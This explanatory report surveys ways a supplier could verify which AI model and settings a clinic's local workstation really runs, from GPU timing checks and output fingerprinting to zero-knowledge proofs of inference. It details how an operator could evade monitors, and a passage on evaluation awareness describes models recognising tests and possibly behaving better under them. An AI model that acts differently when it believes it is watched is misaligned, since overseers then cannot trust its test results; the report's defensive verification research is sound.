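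The version that detected one added instruction among more than 400 in a loop lacked the self-modifying code that protects against running an altered copy elsewhere in memory. With that protection switched on, the routine reached only 75 percent of the card's peak speed because the card sat idle while it fetched the rewritten instructions, and a cheater could use that idle time. Ivanov and colleagues recovered the full speed by adding an inner loop, but the verifier, which has to repeat the calculation to check the answer, then needed more than 8 minutes on one test machine and 39 on another, which they considered too slow to be practical. They believe NVIDIA could fix the problem with a small change to the chip or its instructions, but for now no practical version has both the precise timing and the full protection.

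The location of SAGE's verifier matters even more for the clinic. The verifier runs in an enclave, a protected area of the computer's main Intel processor, about 500 billionths of a second from the graphics card. An outside party has to check the enclave first, using the processor's hardware protections, and the enclave then checks the card. The card needs no secret of its own, but the proof as a whole is not software-only. Ivanov and colleagues also assume that the graphics driver, which currently runs outside the enclave, is trustworthy. The administrator of the clinic's workstation could replace that driver.

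SAGE adds a link between checking the card and running a program on it. After the card passes, the checked routine agrees on a secret key with the enclave, hashes the program that the user wants to run and calls it directly, so no other program can run in between. The guarantee ends when that program finishes, so the enclave has to check the card again before the next one runs. Each check takes about half a second with the fastest version.

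### What timing reveals about a graphics card

Two studies from 2026 ask less of timing. Neither tries to prove that a particular program is running.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for signs of how busy a card is when an outsider can trust neither the card nor the computer around it. A challenger sends the card small puzzles and records how long the answers take. If the card is also running a language model, the puzzles compete with it for the chip's resources and the answers slow down. In a test on an older Nvidia T4, a model with 7 billion weights delayed the answers more than one with 1.1 billion. Different puzzles strain different parts of the chip, so the pattern of delays gives some indication of the type of work.

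The most distinctive test checks the graphics card's memory. The challenger first fills much of it with a block of random data, 60 gigabytes in an experiment with an Nvidia H100. At unpredictable moments, the challenger requests a calculation that needs this data. If the block has been moved to the computer's main memory, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer than if it is still on the card. In the experiment, a model with 72 billion weights did not fit beside the block, so running it pushed part of the block off the card and delayed the next answer.

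The clinic's supplier could adapt this by filling 18 gigabytes of a 24-gigabyte card with random data, leaving 6 for the approved model and its working memory. A much larger model would then not fit. But the clinic could replace the approved 4-gigabyte model with another of the same size, and the answers would be just as fast. Monfared and colleagues do not give rates for false alarms or missed cases, and they state that their measurements do not prove correct execution.

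The other study, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), identifies the chip by measuring how long each group of cores on a card takes to reach different parts of its memory. The resulting map depends on the chip's physical layout and hardly changes. Over six hours at full load, the typical measurement on one card moved by 0.09 clock cycles. A simple classifier used the maps to tell two cards apart with 100 percent accuracy. However, the cards were different products with different numbers of cores, so this result does not show that the method can distinguish two cards of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that.

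The maps also reveal the class of hardware. For example, an Nvidia B200 consists of two joined chips, and reaching memory across the join took 30 cycles longer. To check location, Alpay and Alpay timed messages from 169 computers at known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light does in optical fibre, so a quick reply proves that the card is near. A dishonest host can add delay to appear farther away, but it cannot appear closer than it is. Alpay and Alpay placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations they tried.

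These measurements don't identify the model or the rules it runs under. Alpay and Alpay found that the average delay stayed the same whether a program had reserved 80 or 90 gigabytes of the card's memory. A fingerprint of the chip should be this stable, but that also means it wouldn't change if someone swapped one model for another. Their scheme is meant for customers who rent a card and run the measurement themselves. Here the clinic under suspicion would run it, and an administrator could record the numbers once and send them again later. The fingerprint might still help an honest clinic confirm which card it has.

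### The clinic's workstation at the end of an internet connection

Researchers have run timed checks remotely. Ivanov and colleagues cite two projects that let a verifier check Windows computers elsewhere on a corporate network, and *RealSWATT*, by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, proposes remote checks for embedded devices with strict real-time deadlines. On a corporate network, one company typically controls both the machines and the cables between them, whereas the clinic's supplier controls neither.

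The delays that the supplier would have to notice are mostly very small:

| Experiment | Extra delay from tampering | Position of the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Doku and Dinda: one word swapped in each of 500 passes | 1 to 4 milliseconds | Next to the device, on a serial link |
| Ivanov and colleagues: one instruction added to the loop | About 3.6 milliseconds on average | Inside the same computer |
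| Monfared and colleagues: random data moved off the card | More than 350 milliseconds | Across a cloud network in some tests |

A round trip over an ordinary office connection can easily vary by several milliseconds, for example when someone in the building starts a large download. This variation would hide the first two delays. The third would still be visible, but it shows only that something has displaced the data.

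The supplier could make tampering easier to detect by lengthening the check. In SAGE, one added instruction slows the routine by about 0.7 percent, so a run ten times as long would end 36 milliseconds late instead of 3.6, and normal variation would no longer hide the delay. But a longer run also gives an outside helper more time. Suppose the clinic has another computer in the next room, less than a millisecond away, with a graphics card 10 percent faster than the approved one. Even on a half-second check, the faster card would finish about 45 milliseconds sooner, which is far more time than it needs to receive the nonce and return the answer.

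Ivanov and colleagues defend against remote helpers by keeping the run so short that using a helper would save less time than the network trip takes. If the trip to the next room and back takes one millisecond, the run can last at most 11 milliseconds. An added instruction then delays the answer by only 0.08 milliseconds, which the supplier would have to detect over a connection whose delay varies by several milliseconds. No single run can be both long enough for the added delay to stand out from this variation and short enough to exclude the helper.

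Averaging thousands of short runs would reduce the random variation, but the clinic controls its router and could use it to delay every reply by two milliseconds from the first day. The supplier would take this for a slow connection and extend the deadline to match. The clinic could later remove the delay and use the two milliseconds to consult the computer next door. The supplier cannot rule this out by measuring more carefully, because it can only measure the connection through the clinic's equipment.

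The supplier also has to trust what the clinic says about its hardware. An owner can install a faster card or raise the current card's clock speed, and then has time to spare even without a helper. Gligor and Woo's proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that the attacker does not change the hardware. It also does not apply to a check that examines only the graphics card and not the disk controller, network card or main processor.

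The supplier could shorten the link by installing its own clock at the clinic, perhaps in a small box plugged into the workstation. The internet connection would then no longer affect the measurement. But the clinic could open the box and alter it unless the box protected its clock and signing key from tampering. If it did, the proof would depend on protected hardware.

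## Can a model's answers show which model produced them?

The clinic's visit notes carry some evidence about the model that drafted them. A hash covers only a file on disk and a timed checksum only the contents of memory, so neither covers the run that produces the notes. A verifier can use the evidence from that run by re-running a sample of answers on a trusted copy of the model, by checking a compressed record of the model's internal calculations, or by comparing many answers statistically with those of a reference model.

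### Why identical inputs give different answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token partly at random, favouring high scores, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. The random numbers come from a generator, and two machines that start it from the same seed draw the same numbers.

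The two machines can still produce different text. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a graphics card adds numbers depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling at once. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the text differs from that point on. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one large model on the same input, with the randomness switched off, gave 80 different outputs. The supplier therefore can't just repeat a prompt and reject any answer that differs from its own.

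### Re-running an answer with the same seed

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", avoids the problem by checking the answer one token at a time instead of generating it again:

1. The workstation sends the prompt, its answer and the seed it used.
2. The supplier feeds the prompt and the answer into its trusted copy in a single pass, which gives the copy's logits at every position.
3. At each position, the supplier adds the random noise that the seed dictates and finds the token its copy would have picked.
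4. A position scores zero if that token matches the workstation's. Otherwise, the score is the gap between the two tokens' totals.
5. The supplier averages the scores over many positions and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

Because step 2 uses the workstation's own text up to each point, one changed token does not invalidate the rest of the check. The single pass also takes less time than generating the answer did, because the graphics card can process all the positions at once.

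In symbols, let ℓ be a token's logit, g its random noise and T the temperature. The software picks the token with the largest ℓ + T·g. If the supplier's copy picks token v and the workstation claims token c, the score is

(ℓ(v) + T·g(v)) − (ℓ(c) + T·g(c)).

Suppose "daily" has a logit of 5.0 and noise of 0.1, "weekly" has a logit of 4.6 and noise of 0.7, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 5.1 and 5.3, so the trusted copy picks "weekly". If the workstation wrote "daily", the position scores 0.2, the gap between the totals. Rounding changes the pick mainly when two totals are nearly equal, so honest machines rarely produce large gaps.

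In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion weights, honest machines agreed with the verifier on over 98 percent of tokens. A slightly altered model can agree on more than 95 percent, so the verifier has to average over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues measured success by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of honest from altered runs, and counted only settings with few false alarms. When a 4-bit version replaced the 16-bit original, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 for storing the model's working memory at 8 bits.

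Much of DiFR's effectiveness comes from the shared seed. A simpler check measures how improbable the answer is on average under the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the altered model's temperature until that average matched the expected value, and detection fell almost to chance. The same adjustment failed against DiFR because the seed determines almost every token.

The check is less sensitive when the trusted copy runs on different hardware from the model being tested. For the 30-billion-weight model, ordinary variation between two types of graphics card hid the difference between a temperature of 1.1 and the agreed 1.0. With matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. The clinic's supplier configured the workstation, so it could keep an identical one for the check. Its trusted copy would have to be the same 4-bit file, or the check would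 flag the approved model. If the supplier also installed software that always adds numbers in the same order, it could expect an exact match and would hardly need statistics.

### Recording the model's internal calculations

Text is only a rough record of the calculation that produced it, because two different models often choose the same word. Their activations, the intermediate numbers inside each model, differ even when the words are the same. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the machine save a small record of these activations as it runs. Every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer. It uses the largest because rounding disturbs small values most.

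Storing the last layer's activations for all 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes for an 8-billion-weight model. TOPLOC cuts this to 258 bytes. It finds a polynomial that passes through the 128 chosen points, each a position and a value, and saves only the polynomial's coefficients. The verifier then runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, finds the 128 largest activations, and compares them with the values the polynomial gives at those positions.

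The comparison allows for rounding differences. One of its rules rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in rough magnitude. Honest runs on different cards and with different software produced at most 28 such mismatches, while a different model produced at least 125. A hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer produced at least 67 mismatches, so the check can detect changed instructions as well as changed weights. Ong and colleagues had no errors in these tests, but the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation was narrow. They also expect light retraining and small edits to the instructions to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues later designed a different compressed record that can detect 4-bit quantisation from two tokens.

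These records show that the approved model processed the text, but unlike DiFR's seed, they don't show that it wrote the text. A cheater can write a note with any model, feed the finished note to the approved one, and save a valid record of the activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a company doing this to save money would still have to run the expensive model, which removes most of the savings. But the clinic might have another motive, such as wanting a model that answers questions the approved one declines. Processing each note a second time would then take a few seconds of computing.

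### Comparing answers statistically

Customers of a hosted service often see only text, with no seed and no activations. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that needs only this text. The customer sends each prompt several times to both the service and a reference copy of the model, then counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token. If both sources run the same model, a pair with one answer from each should match at about as many positions as a pair from a single source. Fewer matches between the sources suggest a different model. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models in 2024, and cost under a dollar per service.

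Much shorter answers can also identify a model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models questions such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Ten such questions in four languages gave 40 sets of answers per model, which together serve as its fingerprint. The survey cost about $34.

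A dishonest service might use a substitute model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) estimates the substitute's share by requesting random strings and counting "tells", answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. If the claimed model produces tells at rate a, the substitute at rate q, and the service at rate f, the substitute's share is (f − a) / (q − a). With a = 5 percent, q = 65 percent and f = 23 percent, the share is 18/60, or 30 percent. The number of requests needed to detect a substitute is roughly inversely proportional to its share, so catching one that answers 3 percent of requests takes about ten times as many as catching one that answers 30 percent.

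Honest services complicate all these tests because they run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) observed in *API-TAIL* that such settings tend to shift a whole batch of answers together, whereas using another model for some requests adds a few answers that stand out. Their method calculates how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, corrects for a temperature common to the batch, and counts the remaining outliers.

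In the table below, the chance of detection is what statisticians call a test's power.

| Test | Answers used | Change to detect | Chance of detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250, up to 50 tokens each | Quantised or watermarked model | 77% (median) | 5% |
| Bruckner, 8 sets of answers | About 120, one word each | Different model | 89% | 10.6% |
| Bruckner, all 40 sets | Up to 600, one word each | Different model | 93% | 7.3% |
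| Zhang and colleagues | Set by a trial run | Substitute answers 30% of requests | 85% (mean) | 1.7% |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | Substitute answers 10% of requests | 99% (median of 16 cases) | At most 6.9% |

Each test involved a different task, so the rows should not be read as a ranking. Zhang and colleagues' figures cover only pairs of models whose answers differ enough for the method to work. Bruckner's figures are for the threshold at which false alarms and missed substitutes are equally common. A supplier that used the full fingerprint every day at that threshold would raise about 27 false alarms a year against the average honest machine. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more substitutes.

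### Are software checks unreliable against subtle substitution?

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied hosted services that might swap in a cheaper or quantised model. They found software-only checks unreliable when the swap is subtle, partly because ordinary variation between runs defeats simple comparisons of outputs. They looked to protected hardware instead.

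DiFR considerably weakens that part of the argument. A 4-bit copy of the right model is a subtle substitute, but DiFR can detect it from 300 tokens despite the variation, provided that the service shares its seeds and the verifier has the weights. API-TAIL weakens the argument further because it needs no cooperation from the service, although the verifier still needs the weights. Mei and colleagues also tested two older methods, one from Gao and colleagues and one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which checks whether each answer ranks like a random draw among answers from a genuine copy. When calibrated for the same range of honest settings, neither method detected any 10 percent substitution with 200 requests, so Cai and colleagues' argument holds for those two methods.

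Their conclusion also still holds for closely related models when only their text is checked. In one case from Mei and colleagues, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, running on its developer's own platform. On long answers, API-TAIL detected the substitute at most 7 percent of the time, even when the substitute handled a quarter of 400 requests. Services running 4-bit versions passed on short answers. False accusations are also a risk. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that instructions added by a provider can distort the text enough to make an honest provider look guilty. One service that openly adds its own instructions was flagged by API-TAIL in 79 to 99 percent of audits.

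So Cai and colleagues' conclusion now seems too broad for a verifier who has the weights and can fix the seed, settings and software. The clinic's supplier has the weights and chose the rest. Its difficulty is getting the right answers to check.

### When the owner chooses what to submit

Nearly all this research concerns hosted services. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of such services, and in its scheme the provider or a reseller might misreport the model. The customer receives the answer it wants to check, and a check can look like any other request. *INTELLECT-2*'s use of TOPLOC follows the same logic. The contributors' machines submit all their outputs and the verifier picks some at random. Nobody knows in advance which ones it will pick, so contributors have reason to be honest about every output.

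At the clinic, the answers go to a doctor, and the supplier sees only what the workstation sends. The supplier can get answers by sending its own prompts or by asking for a record of real work.

Prompts about invented patients reveal no patient's private information, but the workstation can identify them as the supplier's and route them to an approved copy while sending the doctors' prompts to another model. This is the honest-copy problem again, except that the clinic must now run the approved copy, on the workstation or a rented server, instead of just storing it. A perfect DiFR score would show only that somebody ran the approved model on the supplier's prompts with the right seed.

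Such a check is still useful if the clinic is honest but careless, because it covers much of the configuration that a manifest leaves out. A few thousand tokens from the program the doctors use would probably reveal a changed temperature, and answers may also reveal an add-on file that retrains the model. Gao and colleagues' test detected models retrained on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

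Asking for a record of real work brings the supplier closer to what it wants to know, but the record must include the prompts as well as the answers, because the trusted copy has to process both. Those prompts contain patients' records, so sending them would give up the privacy that led the clinic to choose a local model. If the clinic removes the names, the record may no longer pass the check, because a model that received "Mrs Okafor, 71" may answer differently from one that receives "the patient, 71".

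The clinic would also choose what goes into the record. It could draft notes with an unapproved model during the day, run the same prompts through the approved model overnight with the required seeds, and submit only the second set. DiFR would correctly accept these drafts because the approved model did generate them. Someone would have to compare the submitted drafts with the notes in the patients' files to discover the switch, and even a mismatch might just mean that the doctor had rewritten the draft.

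The supplier could prevent some of this by requiring the workstation to send a hash of each prompt and answer as soon as it produces the answer. At the end of each day, the supplier would pick ten hashes at random and ask to see the matching texts. The clinic could no longer edit the record afterwards or guess which entries the supplier would pick. But it could still leave runs out of the record, and each of the ten texts would disclose a patient's visit. Having an independent auditor re-run the ten prompts inside the clinic would protect patients better, but the scheme would then depend on the auditor coming to the clinic as well as on software.

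With a watermark, the operator would not have to send the prompts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, train a small add-on that makes a model use certain secret words more often in the summary of its reasoning. An auditor who holds the key needs only the summary to count those words. The method assumes that the operator can use the add-on but cannot copy it, which would be hard to ensure on a workstation whose administrator can read every file. It also certifies only the summary, so another model could have written the accompanying answer. A summary of the reasoning behind a visit note would still contain medical details.

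### What a pass rate estimates

Scheduled behaviour tests serve a different purpose from these identity checks, because different models can pass them. The workstation could run the 200 dose questions every night, with the agreed pass mark of 195, so that nobody has to rely on the score the supplier recorded beside the file's hash.

Chance affects the result. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 97.5 percent will fail a test of 200 random questions about 38 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of only 95 percent will still pass about 6 percent of the time. So a single failure is a reason to repeat the test with new questions before accusing anyone.

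If the supplier asks the same 200 questions every night, the pass rate describes only those questions, and after the first night the clinic could store a refusal for each. Drawing a fresh secret sample from a large pool every night makes the pass rate an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. This is a better measure, but it applies to the doctors' questions only as far as the pool resembles them, and few doctors write questions the way a test designer does.

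Rare failures need surprisingly large tests. Suppose that the model fails on a fraction p of the pool. The chance of seeing no failures in n random questions is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

A perfect score on 200 questions lets the supplier rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 1.5 percent, or 1 in 67. If the staff asked 100 similar questions a week, a rate just under that would mean one or two improper doses a week on average. To rule out rates above 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level, the supplier would need a perfect score on 2,995 questions. At five seconds each, these would take the workstation a little over four hours. The supplier could instead spread them over 15 nights, but the combined result would be valid only if the model and its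 settings stayed the same throughout.

### Tests that the machine can recognise

All these calculations depend on the system treating a test question like any other. If the questions arrive through the supplier's reporting program, the owner can use a short script to send everything from that program to the approved model. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, running cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help, because the script only has to check where they came from.

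Hosted services can cheat in a similar way. DiFR works without a shared seed if the customer sets the temperature to zero, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could then serve the proper model only at that setting. To counter such filtering, Bruckner proposes mixing an unlimited supply of reworded everyday questions into normal traffic, so that the provider cannot tell which requests are checks. The supplier has no normal traffic at the clinic, so it would have to send its questions through the program the doctors use, under an ordinary staff account and at busy times. The clinic's administrator controls both the program and the accounts.

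An owner could also retrain the model to pass the test. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an operator who changes a system and then tunes it to give the old answers to the questions a verifier is likely to ask. They argue that even an unlimited number of queries would not establish whether the system had changed, because the operator has prepared for those queries. A clinic that knew the supplier's style of question could prepare its model this way without knowing the exact questions.

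Finally, the model may recognise a test without the owner's help. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the two apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges. An 8-billion-weight model might do worse, though 200 questions in a row about drug doses would not be hard to recognise as a test. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but if it behaves better during tests, its pass rate will overstate how well it behaves with doctors.

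A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because the clinic's software could recognize the test questions and hide a bad system's faults, but the clinic has little reason to make a good system fail. If the model sets a dose in its answers to 40 of the 200 questions, the supplier has found a real problem, whether or not the clinic knew the questions were a test.

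## Can a cryptographic proof replace trust in the machine?

The checks described so far require the supplier either to trust a program on the clinic's workstation or to rerun the model on the clinic's prompts. A cryptographic proof of inference requires neither. The workstation sends the supplier a file that is practically impossible to produce unless the approved weights turn a given prompt into a given answer. The supplier can check this file without trusting any hardware or software at the clinic. If the proof also hides some of the inputs, such as the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

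### From a model to a proof

Producing and checking a proof takes five steps:

1. The supplier computes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, this is a short value that fits only one set of weights, but anyone who holds the weights can later prove individual facts about them without sending the whole file.
2. The system's designers rewrite the model as a list of constraints, simple equations that link each number in the calculation to earlier ones.
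3. The workstation runs the model on a prompt and keeps every intermediate number. These numbers form the trace.
4. The workstation commits to the trace and then answers random challenges about it. The answers make up the proof.
5. The supplier checks the answers against the two commitments.

Step 2 is always possible because a computer can carry out any calculation as additions and multiplications modulo a large prime p (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*). Some operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are awkward to express this way. For those, the designers provide a table of allowed input-output pairs, and the workstation proves that every pair it used is in the table.

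Take a toy model with two weights, 3 and 2, that receives the inputs 4 and 5. Its constraints are a = 3 × 4, b = 2 × 5 and c = a + b, and the honest trace is 12, 10, 22. Suppose a cheater writes 23 for c. The supplier would notice if it checked each constraint, but the trace of a real model has over a hundred billion numbers. Instead, let eᵢ be the difference between the two sides of constraint i. The supplier picks a random number r and asks for

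E(r) = e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … (mod p).

If all the constraints hold, E(r) is zero for every r. If any constraint fails, E is a polynomial that is zero for fewer values of r than there are constraints. In the toy case, E(r) = r², which is zero only at r = 0. With a hundred billion constraints and 2¹²⁴ possible values of r, a cheater would escape detection less than once in 10²⁶ attempts. The workstation commits to the trace before it learns r, because a cheater who knew r in advance could choose errors that cancel out.

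The supplier cannot compute E(r) without the trace. The sumcheck protocol lets the workstation prove the total in rounds, each of which halves the number of terms, so 37 rounds reduce a hundred billion terms to one. The supplier checks that last term against the commitments. The workstation can take each random number from a hash of everything it has written so far, so the two sides don't need to exchange messages and the whole proof fits in one file.

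In remainder arithmetic with p = 11, 12 and 1 count as the same number, so a cheater could write a = 1 instead of a = 12. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of only about 2.1 billion because small numbers make the prover fast, so it must show for every constraint that neither side can reach p.

### What the proof establishes

Sable proves that the committed model, given a specific prompt and random seed, produces exactly the claimed answer. The answer includes the point where the model stops, because otherwise a cheater could cut a reply short and prove only the part that remained.

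The supplier must compute the commitment from its own copy of the weights, because otherwise the workstation could commit to a different model. It must also send a fresh nonce, from which both sides derive the seed, so that the clinic can't try seeds until it gets an answer it likes. Finally, the supplier needs the full sequence of tokens that went into the model, including any standing instructions, because a proof can be valid even if the prompt contained a hidden extra instruction.

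The proof covers whole-number arithmetic only, so ordinary rounding differences would break it. Sable runs an integer version of the model with 8-bit weights, which would double the clinic's file to about 8 gigabytes. The conversion also changes the model. The integer and 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice for the next token at 86.3 percent of positions. Integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test, so the practical loss may be small. The clinic's supplier would still have to repeat its 200 dose questions on the integer version, because the old score was measured on a different file.

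### Costs in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, which could produce a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead of such systems at thousands of times the computation of the run itself, and bases its own method on protected hardware instead.

Two systems from November 2026 have cut that figure to less than 100. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one server graphics card to prove a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-weight model, 50 times as long as the run itself. FlashProve, from Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, proved about 110 tokens a second from the 400-billion-weight Llama 4 Maverick on one Nvidia H100. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times normal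 GPU time and reports that the only earlier system to prove this model needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

| System | Model | Text in one proof | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion weights | One run | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 183 kB |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds | 141 MB |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion weights, 17 billion active per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | 17 seconds | 19 MB |

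The zkLLM row comes from a comparison in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The rows describe proofs of different claims. Solberg points out that FlashProve by default proves only the most likely next token after a stretch of text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but by a looser standard, and neither setting checks random sampling. FlashProve does hide the weights, whereas each Sable proof exposes a few of the committed values, and after about 19,000 proofs a recipient could reconstruct the entire model. Sable is meant for open-weight models, where this exposure is harmless.

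Proving still requires a lot of memory. Sable needed about 40 gigabytes on the graphics card and 108 gigabytes of main memory. FlashProve needs an 80-gigabyte card and about 290 gigabytes of main memory (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). FlashProve also takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, once per model.

A cryptographic proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. FlashProve's developers proved the security of their protocol in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. But Pogorelec notes that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that Anthropic does not promise that they match.

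### What the clinic would pay

Suppose the clinic's doctors draft 80 notes a day, and each note together with its prompt comes to 4,096 tokens. At Sable's speeds for the 32-billion-weight model, and at the $2.50 an hour that Solberg quotes for renting the card, the daily costs would be:

| | One proof a day | One proof per note |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card time | 92.5 seconds | About 2 hours |
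| Card rental | 6 cents | About $5 |
| Data to send | 141 MB | 11 GB |
| Supplier's checking time on one processor core | 19 seconds | 25 minutes |

Over 250 working days, that is $16 for daily proofs or about $1,300 for proving every note. The clinic's model has a quarter as many weights, so its proofs should cost less, though perhaps more than a quarter as much. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, a model 104 times larger took only 8.3 times as long to prove.

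The rental price is misleading for a clinic, however, because a rented card would have to process the patients' records. To keep those records in the building, the clinic must generate the proofs on its own hardware, and a workstation with a 24-gigabyte card and 32 gigabytes of main memory would fall well short of what Sable used. A smaller model would need less, but Solberg did not test one of this size. Generating the proofs without a graphics card is impractical for now. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with a tenth as many weights as the clinic's, took about 526 seconds on 32 processor threads.

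It is also unclear what the supplier would gain for this money. It has the weights, and an integer model gives identical results on every machine, so it could rerun the prompt and compare the results. Sable's inference engine takes 1.9 seconds for a run whose proof takes 19 seconds to check, although the run uses a graphics card and the check uses one processor core. Proofs are worth their cost mainly when the verifier can't repeat the run. The customers of a company with secret weights are in that position, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) is aimed at them.

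The clinic's supplier has the weights but can't repeat the run either, because it must not see the prompts. Sable's verifier needs the whole prompt, and FlashProve hides the weights, which doesn't help a supplier who already has them. Designers of a zero-knowledge proof can choose which inputs stay secret, so in principle a system could publish the weights and hide the prompt. The supplier would then receive a hash of each note and a proof that the approved model wrote that note from some patient's record. For a clinic, this would be the best reason to use a zero-knowledge proof.

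### Proofs about filters, test scores and pipelines

A proof can cover any program that the designers can write as constraints, not only the model. The output filter is a good candidate because a hash shows only that the filter is on the disk. If the filter's steps are among the constraints, each proof shows that the approved filter processed that particular note. The proof can also cover the supplier's standing instructions as a fixed, public part of the prompt. Anthropic has considered a related rule for its own servers, under which the model would run only with a signature from a safety classifier.

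Test scores can be proved in a similar way. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) bundle proofs of a model's answers to a set of questions into one attestation, which shows that a fixed set of secret weights reached a stated score. If the 200 dose questions and answers came to 40,000 tokens, proving them at Sable's batch rate would take about ten minutes. The clinic's supplier does not need such a proof, because it can run the test on its own copy. A regulator without access to the weights might find it useful, provided that the regulator chose the questions, because a developer who chose them could try fifty sets and publish the proof for the highest-scoring set.

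Scaramuzza and colleagues extend the idea to the whole process of building and running a model. Their framework, ZKMLOps, adds proofs to the routine steps of a development pipeline, so that a company can show an auditor that it used an approved model or a suitable dataset without handing over either. They apply it to a financial risk audit and compare several proof systems on models of increasing complexity. They consider the approach viable mainly when results aren't needed immediately, because generating proofs is slow.

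Such a pipeline proof could fill one of the gaps left by signed hashes. Converting a 16-bit model to 4 bits is ordinary arithmetic, so whoever does it could in principle prove that the smaller file came from the tested original, without an outsider having to repeat the conversion. The summary of *AViD Workshop 2026* singles out proofs of which model version is running as practical with current methods and useful to auditors who want to know whether an earlier evaluation still applies.

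### Auditing a sample of answers

If proving every answer costs too much, a verifier can demand proofs for a few and rely on the prover not knowing which. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed such a scheme for hosted services:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the full-precision model it claims to run.
2. With each answer, it returns a commitment to the logits behind each token.
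3. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and reveals who it is only after the answer arrives.
4. The company recalculates the answer with the full-precision model and proves how far the recorded logits are from the correct ones.

Ordinary rounding rarely produces large distances. Guo and colleagues set a threshold and estimate that an honest answer would exceed it less than once in 100,000 audits. When a smaller model replaced the claimed one, 42 to 99 percent of answers exceeded the threshold. When an 8-bit version replaced it, 1.3 to 10.3 percent did.

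If a company cheats on a fraction α of requests, and an audit of a dishonest answer exposes it with probability d, the number of audits needed for a 95 percent chance of catching it is

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − αd).

For α = 0.1 and d = 0.01, N is about 3,000 audits. That is trivial for a service with millions of customers, but the clinic would need more than a month to write that many notes. A different model is easier to detect, and at d = 0.42 about 70 audits are enough.

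Guo and colleagues describe their framework as needing no trusted hardware, but in their experiments the recalculation in step 4 ran inside a hardware enclave on an Intel processor, so their results depend on that enclave. They allow for a zero-knowledge proof in its place, with more overhead. The enclave itself took 400 to 900 times as long as the original run on graphics cards. Sable and FlashProve now have lower overheads, and the enclave's remaining advantage is that it can handle ordinary arithmetic with rounding.

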